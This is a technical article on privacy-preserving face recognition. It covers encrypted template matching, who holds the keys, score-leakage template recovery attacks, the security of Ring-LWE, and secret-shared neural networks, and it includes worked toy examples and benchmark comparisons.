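The provider now has an encrypted score but can't tell whether it exceeds the threshold, because "greater than" is neither an addition nor a multiplication. It has to approximate the comparison with a polynomial. One simple choice is to subtract the threshold from the score and then apply this formula repeatedly:

$$x \leftarrow \frac{3x - x^3}{2}$$

Each round moves positive values towards 1 and negative values towards −1. Anna's good selfie scores 0.89, and subtracting the threshold of 0.35 leaves 0.54. Two rounds turn that into 0.90, a clear yes. Her selfie in the dark room scores 0.33, which leaves −0.02, and it takes 11 rounds to get below −0.9. Each round needs two multiplications in a row, so the second selfie needs 22 in a row. The provider can't see which scores are close to the threshold, so it must run the full number of rounds on all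 of them.

More multiplications in a row require a larger modulus, the number at which values wrap around, to leave room for the error. A larger modulus makes the encryption easier to break unless the ring degree rises too, and increasing either slows every operation. Practical systems use polynomials that need fewer multiplications than this one, but many avoid the problem by having someone decrypt the score and compare it unencrypted.

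### From one face to a million

Boddeti's method repeats the whole calculation for each person in the gallery. HERS, a 2022 method by Engelsma, Jain and Boddeti, rearranges the gallery so that one calculation covers thousands of people. One ciphertext holds everybody's first number, the next holds everybody's second number, and so on. Suppose the gallery contains Anna (2, 1, 2), Ben (1, −2, 2) and Carla (2, −2, 1). The ciphertexts hold (2, 1, 2), (1, −2, −2) and (2, 2, 1). For the probe (2, 2, 1), the provider computes

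$$2 \times (2, 1, 2) + 2 \times (1, -2, -2) + 1 \times (2, 2, 1) = (8, 0, 1)$$

and has all three scores without rotating anything.

*IDFace* speeds this up in two ways. First, it replaces the 341 numbers furthest from zero in a 512-number template with 1 or −1, depending on their sign, and the rest with 0. It does the same to the probe but keeps as few as 63 nonzero numbers, so the server can add or subtract 63 ciphertexts instead of multiplying 512. Second, because the scores are now small whole numbers, it fits several people's scores in one slot. For example, a slot containing 705 could hold scores of 7 and 5, since 705 = 7 × 100 + 5. At the fastest setting, each slot holds eight people's scores.

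With these changes, an ordinary eight-core processor searched a million encrypted templates in 126 milliseconds, twice as long as an unprotected search took. At a 1% false alarm rate on IJB-C, the share of people found fell from 96.42% to 95.19%. Keeping 341 numbers of the probe raised the share to 95.95% but slowed the search to 753 milliseconds.

Much of the speed of *IDFace* comes from leaving the probe unencrypted. If the phone encrypted its probe for HERS, it would have to send a separate ciphertext for each of the 512 numbers, because each number multiplies a whole row of slots. HyDia, a 2025 method, needs only one ciphertext because it stores the gallery along its diagonals. For Anna, Ben and Carla, these are (2, −2, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, −2). The provider multiplies them by the probe (2, 2, 1) and its rotations (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2), then adds the products to get (8, 0, 1) again.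 HyDia also applies the threshold under encryption.

Each size of rotation requires its own key, which the client must generate and send. *Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support*, by De Micheli, Hafiz and colleagues at LG Electronics (2026), reduces the number of keys by combining small and large steps. For example, the provider can rotate by 100 places by rotating by 96 and then by 4. Keys for 1 to 31 places and for multiples of 32 cover every rotation up to 511 with 46 keys instead of 511. The paper reports 91% fewer keys, which saved the client about 14 GB of memory. If memory use is proportional to the number of keys, the remaining keys would still take up more than 1 GB, a lot for a phone. The server's peak memory for galleries of up to a million entries fell from over 33 GB to 11 GB.

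The team also moved the work to graphics processors. According to the paper's abstract, one graphics processor searched 65,536 people in under a second, although the introduction gives the limit as 32,768. With up to eight processors, the limit rose to 524,288.

### Why the timings are hard to compare

Going by the headline figures, *IDFace* on a desktop processor beats eight graphics processors, but the systems do different jobs.

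| System | Gallery and time | Hardware | Probe encrypted? | What the key holder decrypts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boddeti | 1 template, 2.45 ms | One desktop core | Yes | The score |
| *IDFace* | 1 million, 126 ms | Eight-core desktop | No | Every score |
| De Micheli and colleagues | 65,536, under 1 s | One graphics processor | Yes | Whether, or where, there is a match |
| De Micheli and colleagues | 524,288, under 1 s | Up to eight graphics processors | Yes | Same |

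*IDFace* made a fairer comparison by rebuilding earlier methods and running them all on one machine with unencrypted probes. These methods included Blind-Match, which splits each embedding into smaller parts, and two versions of a method by Bassit and colleagues that replaces encrypted multiplications with look-up tables.

| Method | Time to search a million | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.063 s | 2 GB |
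| Boddeti (2018) | 6,210 s | 132 GB |
| Bassit and colleagues (2023) | 1,026 s | 131 GB |
| Blind-Match (2024) | 233 s | 16.5 GB |
| HERS (2022) | 48.9 s | 16.5 GB |
| Bassit and colleagues (2025) | 0.545 s | 132 GB |
| *IDFace* (2025) | 0.126 s | 4.1 GB |

The times for Boddeti's method and the 2023 method are estimates from a gallery of 1,000. All the timings used random vectors instead of faces, which shouldn't affect speed. The researchers had an interest in their own method winning, and the unencrypted probes favor it because it was designed for them.

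By Boddeti's figures, a million comparisons would take about half an hour and 16 GB. The rebuilt version took three times as long and eight times the space, probably for security reasons. Boddeti's table of settings lists the same moduli and the same 128-bit security for ring degrees from 128 to 4,096, but security should rise steeply with the degree. For 512-number embeddings, Boddeti uses a degree of 1,024 and what appears to be a 110-bit modulus, while *IDFace* uses a degree of 8,192 and a 220-bit modulus for the same stated security. Boddeti's 16 KB template therefore looks too small to be safe.

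CryptoLab, a company whose researcher Junbum Shin co-wrote *IDFace*, claims in its publicity that its GPU-based system searches tens of millions of encrypted templates in milliseconds. De Micheli and colleagues cite this claim but found no research paper with results for the system.

### Who holds the key

Whoever has the private key can decrypt every template encrypted under it. If the provider keeps the key, homomorphic encryption protects Anna from a thief who copies only the database, but not from the provider.

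Boddeti keeps the key on Anna's phone. The provider sends back an encrypted score, which the phone decrypts. The provider can't read her face, but it also can't tell whether she matched, and it can't rely on her phone to report the result, since a fraudster could have modified the app. Boddeti assumes everyone follows the protocol, which is a poor assumption for a login system. If the bank trusted the phone, on-device matching would be simpler.

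The bank can instead hold the key and rent only the computing. In *CipherFace* (Serengil and Ozpinar, 2025), the bank encrypts the gallery on its own computers, a cloud service computes the encrypted distances, and the bank decrypts them itself and applies the threshold. This hides Anna's face from the cloud company, but not from the bank. Comparing one pair of 512-number embeddings took about 35 milliseconds, so a million comparisons would take nearly ten hours. Template inversion has turned embeddings back into images, which Serengil and Ozpinar say nobody can do, so the encryption is more necessary than they suggest.

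A third option is to give the key to another party. *IDFace* uses two servers. The local server receives the person's face, computes the embedding and compares it with the encrypted gallery. It sends the encrypted scores to a key server, which decrypts them, finds the highest and returns its position if it exceeds the threshold. The key server could be an independent company or a tamper-resistant device. Someone who steals the gallery from the local server can't read it, but an insider there can still copy the face of everyone who walks up to the camera. To prevent that, the phone could encrypt the probe with the key server's public key, but this would make the search slower.

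The two servers must not collude, and the key server must not decrypt everything the local server sends. A malicious local server could take the encrypted first number of Anna's embedding, multiply it by ten, and submit the result as a score. The key server's answer would reveal whether the number was above a tenth of the threshold, and repeating this with other multipliers would narrow down its value. *IDFace* considers only passive attackers and leaves this kind of attack to future work.

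Splitting the key prevents any one party from decrypting everything. In the toy scheme, the key 7 can be split into 3 and 4. To decrypt (579, 552), one holder computes 579 × 3, which wraps to 737, and the other computes 579 × 4, which wraps to 316. Subtracting both from 552 gives 499 after wrapping, which decodes to 5 as before. Each holder has to add a little noise to its answer, because otherwise anyone could work out its share of the key by division.

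Anna's phone is a bad choice for one of the holders. If it reported 437 instead of 737, the result would be 799, and the score would rise from 5 to 8. The phone could cheat this way unless it also had to prove that it computed its answer correctly. The bank and an independent company could each hold a share instead. Both would have to be online for every login, and together they could still decrypt the whole gallery.

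Boddeti notes that a server can convert a ciphertext from one key to another without decrypting it, so a bank can replace an exposed key without asking its customers for new selfies. But a thief who copied the gallery before the conversion can still decrypt that copy with the old key.

### What exact scores give away

The person who submits a probe in this design usually knows its embedding, because their own device computed it. If they also learn the exact score, they have one linear equation about the stored template. Suppose Anna's template is an unknown (*a*, *b*, *c*), and a dishonest client submits three probes and sees these scores:

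$$2a + 2b + c = 8, \qquad a - 2b + 2c = 4, \qquad 2a - 2b + c = 4$$

Subtracting the third equation from the first gives *b* = 1, and the other two then give *a* = 2 and *c* = 2. For a real embedding, 512 independent probes give 512 equations in 512 unknowns:

$$Px = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = P^{-1}s$$

Here each row of *P* is a probe, *s* is the list of scores and *x* is the template. A laptop can solve this in a fraction of a second. The eigenface search attack on ArcFace's scores had to submit 40,000 pictures because it did not use their embeddings.

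Bassit and colleagues described an attack on this weakness in 2023, in *Template Recovery Attack on Homomorphically Encrypted Biometric Recognition Systems with Unprotected Threshold Comparison*. It targets systems that encrypt the templates but decrypt the score before comparing it with the threshold, as *CipherFace*, *IDFace* and Boddeti's method all do. The risk depends on who sees the scores. In *CipherFace*, the customer sees them, but the customer can decrypt the templates anyway. In *IDFace*, the key server receives a score for every person in the gallery at each search. If its operator knew the probes used in 512 suitable searches, they could solve for all one million templates at once.

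Rounding the scores doesn't help much. Even if a service reports only two decimal places, a client who submits 1,024 random unit vectors could recover a template with a similarity of about 0.998 to the real one, according to the usual formula for least-squares errors.

Encrypting the probe also helps a dishonest client, because the provider can't check that the probe is a face embedding. If the client can read the score, the probe (100, 10, 1) returns 100 × 2 + 10 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 212, whose digits are Anna's whole template, in a single query. A real slot has room for only a few numbers at a time, so this attack would take more queries. An impostor can also cheat without reading the score. If a stranger's similarity to Anna is 0.05, the stranger can multiply their embedding by 20 before encrypting it, and the score becomes 1. To prevent this, the provider would have to compute the probe's length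 under encryption and check that too. The provider also can't run a liveness check, since it receives no picture, so a thief with a leaked embedding of Anna could submit it directly.

Returning only yes or no makes an attack slower but doesn't rule it out. An attacker who has found one accepted probe can mix it with a rejected one and adjust the proportions until the answer flips. At that point the score equals the threshold, which gives an equation like those above. If each point takes ten queries, 512 points take about 5,000 queries. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) covers attacks that use only yes-or-no answers. Locking the account after a few failures would stop this attack, but the party that decrypts the answers has to count the failures, because the provider can't read the encrypted results.

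### The assumption behind the encryption

In the toy scheme, an attacker could try every key from 0 to 999. Real keys are far too long for that, and the attacker has to work them out from the ciphertexts. Without the small errors this would be easy, because each ciphertext would give exact linear equations for the key, just as exact scores do for a template. The errors make the equations slightly wrong, and ordinary methods of solving them magnify the mistakes until the answer is useless. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors, or LWE:

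$$b = As + e$$

Here *s* is the secret key, *e* the errors and *A* a table of random numbers. An attacker who knows *A* and *b* has to find *s*.

For a key of 8,192 numbers, a fully random square table would have 67 million entries. Ring-LWE uses a table in which each column is the previous one shifted by one place, with the sign flipped on the number that wraps around. The first column determines the rest, so the software needs to store only 8,192 numbers. Face matching under encryption would be impractical without this saving. The schemes used by Boddeti and by De Micheli and colleagues both assume that Ring-LWE is hard to solve. Nobody has proved this, and the table's regular pattern gives attackers a structure to exploit.

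### The November 2026 attack

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by AI, that exploits this pattern. Before the paper appeared, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote that Ring-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, though the attack was impractical. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), received the results in advance. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

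$$n^{\,\text{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

where *n* is the ring degree and *k*, the rank, is the number of polynomials that the scheme combines. For a fixed rank, this grows much more slowly with the degree than the cost of earlier attacks. If it were exactly *n* to the power log₂ *n*, the attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps at degree 256 and 2¹⁶⁹ at degree 8,192. The exponent grows less than threefold while the degree grows 32-fold. In earlier attacks, with the modulus fixed, the exponent grows roughly in step with the degree.

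The attack would take far more computation than these round numbers suggest. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for encryption and signatures meant to resist quantum computers. The attack also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. CIRG expects improvements soon. Aaronson later wrote, in a note quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the effect on encryption may depend on whether someone can reduce the computation a higher rank requires.

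The result is more relevant to homomorphic encryption than to the standards for two reasons. First, homomorphic encryption uses larger degrees. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that standardised schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, and that the attack gains its advantage only at extremely large degrees. *CipherFace* and *IDFace* use 8,192. Second, designers strengthen ML-KEM and ML-DSA by raising the rank, and the attack works poorly at higher ranks, but they scale up homomorphic encryption by raising the degree and keeping the rank low. Its rings are also of the type that the attack covers.

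This doesn't mean that encrypted face galleries are closer to being broken. Designers of homomorphic encryption raise the degree mainly so that they can use a larger modulus, and they choose the two together so that known attacks still take about 2¹²⁸ operations. The new attack would have to take fewer than that to weaken the encryption, and it takes more as the degree rises. Scaling up CIRG's figure of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ by the same formula would give more than 2²⁶⁰⁰ at degree 8,192. This is only a rough guide because, as Ryan notes, the modulus and the size of the errors also strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. ML-KEM's modulus has 12 bits, while those in *CipherFace* and *IDFace* have 200 and 220.

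Neither CIRG nor Ryan gives a cost estimate for homomorphic encryption, and CIRG's published estimates cover only ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* contains complete sets of recommended parameters, which would be a good starting point for one.

*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) describes a separate attack that needs no quantum computer. It targets Ring-LWE with keys made only of zeros and ones, the kind Boddeti's scheme uses. ChatGPT wrote the text under the direction of the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The attack depends on a theorem from other recent preprints and is not practical, according to the text, which gives no key size at which it would outperform existing attacks.

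A provider could move to a scheme that doesn't use lattices. *IDFace* also runs on the Paillier cryptosystem, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, but a search of a million people then takes 7 seconds instead of 126 milliseconds. Paillier would be a poor replacement, because a large quantum computer could factor those numbers with a method known since the 1990s. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI also said in a joint statement in December that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new US standards. Anthropic's attack did not break LWE without the ring structure, but the much larger tables this version needs would make encrypted face matching far slower.

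A thief can keep a stolen gallery of encrypted faces until someone finds a way to decrypt it. The provider therefore can't wait to change schemes until an attack comes closer, as it can with most encrypted data. Grother's 2004 portrait still matched photographs taken 17 years later, so templates stolen today could still identify many people in the 2040s.

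## Running the whole recogniser without seeing the image

Encrypted matching starts from an embedding, so somebody has to run the neural network on Anna's unencrypted picture first. If her phone does this, the provider has to hand out a network that may have taken millions of photographs to train, and a competitor can copy it. Ao and Boddeti add that a client computing its own embeddings can submit made-up ones, which makes it easier to recover stored templates from exact scores. Some clients, such as cheap door cameras, may be too weak to run the network.

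The provider can avoid these problems by running the network on an encrypted picture. Phones' limited computing power is a poor reason to do this, because they can run a small recogniser themselves. MobileFaceNet, which was designed for phones, has only about a million parameters, and Skuta (2025), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning with Secure Multi-Party Computation*, reports that it is 99.45% accurate on LFW.

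### Encrypted eigenfaces in 2009

*Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition* (Erkin, Franz and colleagues, 2009) describes an early system of this kind. In its example, an airport has a picture of a traveller and the police have a list of suspects. The airport must not see the list, and the police must not see the picture or learn the result.

1. The airport encrypts each of the picture's 10,304 pixels with the Paillier cryptosystem and sends them to the police, who can add the encrypted numbers and multiply them by numbers they know.
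2. The police subtract the average face and compute how much of each of 12 eigenfaces the picture contains. This takes only sums and multiplications by known numbers, so they need no help.
3. The police compute the encrypted distance from these 12 weights to every face on the list. For this they need the squares of the weights, which the airport helps them compute.
4. The two sides compare the distances in pairs and keep the smaller of each pair, as in a knockout tournament. The threshold takes part as an extra entry with identity 0.
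5. The airport decrypts the winner's identity. A 0 means that nobody on the list matched.

In step 3, the police hide each weight by adding a random number. Suppose the weight is 5 and the random number is 8. The airport decrypts 13, squares it and returns an encrypted 169. The police know the 8 and have the encrypted 5, so they can subtract 2 × 8 × 5 and 8² under encryption, which leaves an encrypted 25, the square of the weight.

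With 320 faces on the list, a search took 40 seconds on an ordinary workstation, or 18 seconds if the computers had prepared parts of the encryption in advance. The two sides exchanged 7.25 MB in up to 29 rounds of messages, but both ran on one machine, so the times exclude network delays. Each extra face added about 0.05 seconds, so searching a million faces would take about 15 hours.

Encryption didn't reduce accuracy, which was about 96%, but the test pictures showed only 40 people, facing the camera against a dark background. Eigenfaces work well with encryption, but modern recognisers need operations that encryption doesn't support.

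### Bootstrapping

A modern network alternates between convolutional layers and a function called ReLU. The convolutional layers compute weighted sums, much as the eigenface method does. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. As with the threshold in encrypted matching, the provider has to replace ReLU with a polynomial. A polynomial that closely approximates ReLU needs many multiplications in a row, and after a few layers the ciphertexts can't be multiplied any further.

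Bootstrapping refreshes a ciphertext so that the provider can go on multiplying. The client gives the provider an encrypted copy of the private key, and the provider carries out the steps of decryption under encryption. In the toy scheme for encrypted matching, decrypting (579, 552) meant computing 552 − 579 × 7 and rounding the result. The provider can do the same with an encrypted 7, which produces a new ciphertext that still contains the answer, 5. Rounding is hard because it needs another polynomial. Ao and Boddeti report that one bootstrapping takes about a hundred times as long as multiplying two ciphertexts.

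### CryptoFace: a small network for each patch

CryptoFace, Ao and Boddeti's system, splits a 64-by-64-pixel face image into four 32-by-32 patches. Each patch has its own network with 13 convolutional layers, shallow enough to need bootstrapping only once. The server runs the four networks in parallel, multiplies each output by a matrix and adds the results to get an embedding of 256 numbers. During training, the networks also learn to predict which part of the face each patch came from, so that the embedding reflects where features are.

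A quadratic polynomial replaces each ReLU, and the networks train with these polynomials from the start. Computing 2*x*² + 4*x* + 6 takes two multiplications in a row, one to square *x* and one to double the square. Ao and Boddeti rewrite such a polynomial as 2(*x*² + 2*x* + 3) and move the 2 into the weights of a convolutional layer beforehand, so only the squaring remains.

The phone can't scale the embedding to length 1 in advance, because the server computes it. The server therefore has to do the scaling under encryption, and it multiplies by an approximation instead of dividing. If *t* is the sum of the squares of the embedding's numbers, the server uses

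$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{t}} \approx \beta_2 t^2 + \beta_1 t + \beta_0$$

The developers choose the three coefficients so that the formula is exact at the average *t* and at one standard deviation on either side. If the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 20, the formula gives 0.09526 at *t* = 110, close enough to the true value of 0.09535. At *t* = 200, it gives 0.087 instead of 0.071, so an unusual picture could get a badly wrong score.

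Ao and Boddeti compared CryptoFace with two earlier encrypted networks, MPCNN and AutoFHE, which they adapted from general image classification. The accuracy is the average over LFW and four harder benchmarks.

| System | Picture size | Bootstrappings | Accuracy | Time per check | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPCNN, smaller network | 64 × 64 | 31 | 85.60% | 7,367 s | 286 GB |
| MPCNN, larger network | 64 × 64 | 43 | 89.64% | 9,845 s | 286 GB |
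| AutoFHE | 64 × 64 | 8 | 82.69% | 4,001 s | 286 GB |
| CryptoFace | 64 × 64 | 1 per patch | 89.42% | 1,364 s | 269 GB |
| CryptoFace | 96 × 96 | 1 per patch | 90.99% | 1,395 s | 276 GB |
| CryptoFace | 128 × 128 | 1 per patch | 91.46% | 1,446 s | 277 GB |

CryptoFace performs as well as the larger MPCNN network but takes 23 minutes instead of 2.7 hours. Bootstrapping takes 10% of CryptoFace's time, compared with 70% of MPCNN's, and convolutions take most of the rest of CryptoFace's time. Larger pictures take hardly any longer because the server processes the extra patches in parallel. But Ao and Boddeti needed a rented server with 96 processors and 768 GB of memory to check one face, and Anna would not wait 23 minutes for the result.

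CryptoFace is also less accurate than an ordinary recogniser. An ordinary recogniser trained on CASIA-WebFace averages 94.70% on the same five benchmarks, even though CASIA-WebFace has less than an eighth as many photographs as CryptoFace's training set. The gap is widest for turned heads, probably because each patch then contains a different part of the face. On CFP-FP, CryptoFace scores 85% to 88%, while an unprotected ArcFace network scores 98.30%.

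The error rate of the system Ao and Boddeti tested is unknown at the threshold a bank would use. Each check was so slow that they tested only 1,200 pairs from IJB-C, half of them showing different people. Those 600 pairs are too few to show whether the system meets NIST's limit of one false accept in 10,000.

As in Boddeti's method, the client holds the key, so the bank has to trust Anna's phone to report the result. Ao and Boddeti argue that a dishonest client can't recover a stored embedding because it learns only whether the faces match. But by their formula, the client decrypts the score minus the threshold, which is as useful to an attacker as the exact score. The eigenface attack needs 40,000 scores, which would take about 21 months at 23 minutes each. A faster version of CryptoFace would lose this accidental protection.

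### Faster encrypted networks since 2025

Newer software and hardware have reduced the memory and time that encrypted networks need. *FHEON* (2025) runs several networks on consumer processors and reports the lowest memory use so far for encrypted networks on such hardware. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) explains that memory is a problem because the keys for bootstrapping and rotation are very large and the server needs them throughout.

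*NPUFHE* (2026) used an AI accelerator to run a 20-layer general image classifier, not a face recogniser, in 9.87 seconds, compared with 810.70 seconds on an ordinary processor. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. The pictures were 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as one of CryptoFace's patches, so four accelerators might check a small face in well under a minute.

Specialised chips could bring a larger improvement. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that the chip performed arithmetic on encrypted data 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core server processor. A 1,074-fold speedup would cut CryptoFace's 1,364 seconds to 1.3 seconds. However, these figures are for single operations, and a full network also has to move a lot of data. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls the chip a proof of concept that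 is not yet useful as a product.

### Splitting the picture between servers

Secret sharing takes far less computation than homomorphic encryption, but it needs at least two servers. Anna's phone splits every pixel value into random-looking shares and sends one to each server. Suppose the arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, and the two servers hold shares of *x* = 3 and *y* = 4. To add the numbers, each server adds its own two shares without sending anything to the other.

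To multiply them, the servers use three numbers that somebody prepared and shared out in advance: two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and their product. The servers put together their shares of *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*. These differences reveal nothing about *x* and *y*, because neither server knows *a* or *b*. The servers then use the identity

$$xy = ab + (x-a)\,b + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)(y-b)$$

| Number | Server A's share | Server B's share | Total |
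|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 812 | 191 | 3 |
| *y* | 650 | 354 | 4 |
| *x* + *y* | 462 | 545 | 7 |
| *a* | 600 | 405 | 5 |
| *b* | 120 | 887 | 7 |
| *ab* | 900 | 135 | 35 |
| *x* − *a* (revealed) | 212 | 786 | −2 |
| *y* − *b* (revealed) | 530 | 467 | −3 |
| *xy* | 866 | 146 | 12 |

Server A computes 900 − 2 × 120 − 3 × 600 + 6 = −1,134, which wraps to 866. Server B does the same without the final 6 and gets 146. The two shares add up to 1,012, which wraps to 12. The servers must use new random numbers for every multiplication, because reusing *a* would reveal the difference between two secret values.

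Servers can also test whether a shared number is positive by working on shares of its individual bits. This lets them use the real ReLU instead of a polynomial, so they can run a network trained in the ordinary way. But each comparison takes several rounds of messages, and a network makes millions of comparisons.

### CryptoMask: comparing scores in secret

*CryptoMask* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses secret sharing only for the last step, comparing the scores with the threshold. A cloud server stores an encrypted gallery, and a verifier, such as the bank, sends an encrypted embedding. The cloud computes the encrypted scores and adds a random number to each before returning them. If a score is 8 and the random number is 300, the verifier decrypts 308 and the cloud keeps −300. These two shares add up to 8, but neither side can work out the score alone.

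The two sides then compare every shared score with the threshold, add up the matches in shared form and check whether the total is above zero. The verifier learns only whether the gallery contains a match, which blocks attacks that solve equations built from exact scores. For 100 million faces, Bai and colleagues report up to 144 times less traffic than earlier encrypted matching methods.

CryptoMask doesn't hide Anna's picture from the verifier, which needs an embedding before it can start. It also relies on a trusted party to generate the keys, and that party could decrypt a copy of the gallery.

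### A face network on three servers

Skuta ran two complete face recognisers on secret-shared pictures, using three servers and a protocol called ABY3. The provider can secret-share the network's weights too, so the servers learn neither the picture nor the network. If the weights are public, the servers can multiply by them without exchanging messages.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on LFW | No protection | Secret weights | Public weights |
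|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 25.6 million | 99.73% | 0.27 s | 41.1 s | 26.3 s |
| MobileFaceNet | 1 million | 99.45% | 0.29 s | 24.6 s | 17.0 s |

MobileFaceNet with secret weights is about 55 times as fast as CryptoFace, and it ran on a single workstation. Skuta took the accuracy figures from tests without protection. Accuracy should be nearly the same for shared pictures because the network is the same, but he didn't check whether rounding changes the results.

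Public weights save time but remove the main reason for the system, because Anna's phone can then download MobileFaceNet and compute the embedding itself.

The measured times are also shorter than they would be in practice because all three servers ran on one machine. When Skuta added an artificial delay to each message, the total time rose in proportion to the delay, and more steeply for ResNet50. If a neural network needs 1,000 rounds of messages and each takes 20 milliseconds, the delays add 20 seconds. Putting the servers in one building would shorten the delays but make it easier for one intruder to reach all three.

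Skuta doesn't say how much data the servers exchanged, but a rough estimate is possible. A layer that produces 64 channels of 112 by 112 numbers has about 800,000 results. If each server sends 8 bytes per result, it sends 6.4 MB for that layer alone, nearly as much as the whole search by Erkin and colleagues. ReLU adds more traffic.

### If the servers collude

ABY3 splits every number into three shares and gives each of its three servers two of them, so any two servers that combine their shares can read everything, including Anna's picture.

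*Pura* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares encrypted embeddings on two servers. It argues that competing cloud companies would not collude, because a company that handed over its part of the key would give a rival evidence of its misconduct. This is a reasonable argument about company policy, but it doesn't cover a court order to both companies, or a thief who breaks into one and later into the other. The IDScan intruder had access for five months, long enough to try a second target.

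Servers can limit the damage from separate thefts by regularly changing the shares of stored templates. Server A adds a random number to its share and server B subtracts the same number. If the random number is 40, the shares of the value 3 change from 812 and 191 to 852 and 151. A thief who stole A's old share and B's new one would get 963 instead of 3. This doesn't help if the thief copies both shares before they change again.

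CryptoFace avoids the problem because one server does all the computation and only the client has the key, but it loses most of its speed as a result.

### If a server cheats

All these systems assume that everyone follows the protocol. Erkin and colleagues thought this reasonable for an airport and the police, who both have reputations to protect and want a correct result. An attacker who hacks a server has neither motive. In the example with two servers, an attacker who controls server A can add 100 to its share of a score, which raises the total by 100. The attacker could let in a stranger this way without learning anything about the stranger's face.

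Servers can detect such changes by attaching a tag to every number. The tag is the number multiplied by a secret that the servers hold only in shares. If the secret is 6, the tag for 3 is 18. When server A adds 1 to its share, the number becomes 4, but the tag is still 18 instead of 24. To escape detection, A would also have to add 6 to the tag, but it doesn't know the secret.

The servers then have to process a tag with every number, which roughly doubles the work. They also have to check the random numbers prepared for multiplication, often by using up one set to test another. The doubled work alone would raise MobileFaceNet's time from 24.6 seconds to about 50.

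A simpler network can offset some of this overhead. *Banners*, by Ibarrondo, Chabanne and Önen, uses binarized networks, which replace most of the numbers with 1 or −1, so multiplying two of them only requires checking whether their signs agree. Binarizing a network usually makes it less accurate. According to the thesis *Privacy-preserving biometric systems with advanced cryptographic techniques*, Banners runs on three servers and protects against malicious ones as long as most are honest.

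Tags show that the servers did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the provider supplied the right network. A malicious provider could replace the recogniser with a network that reports a match only for women. The provider couldn't read the answer, but it could watch whether Anna logged in or tried again, and so learn her sex. CryptoFace has the same weakness, since its provider chooses the network it runs on the encrypted picture.

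Anna's app could test the provider by occasionally submitting a saved picture for which it knows the right answer. The provider can't tell an encrypted test from a real login. If the provider used a network that gave wrong answers in one check out of ten, 20 tests would have an 88% chance of catching at least one. Those tests would take about seven and a half hours with CryptoFace. A network that gave wrong answers only for certain faces could still pass them all.
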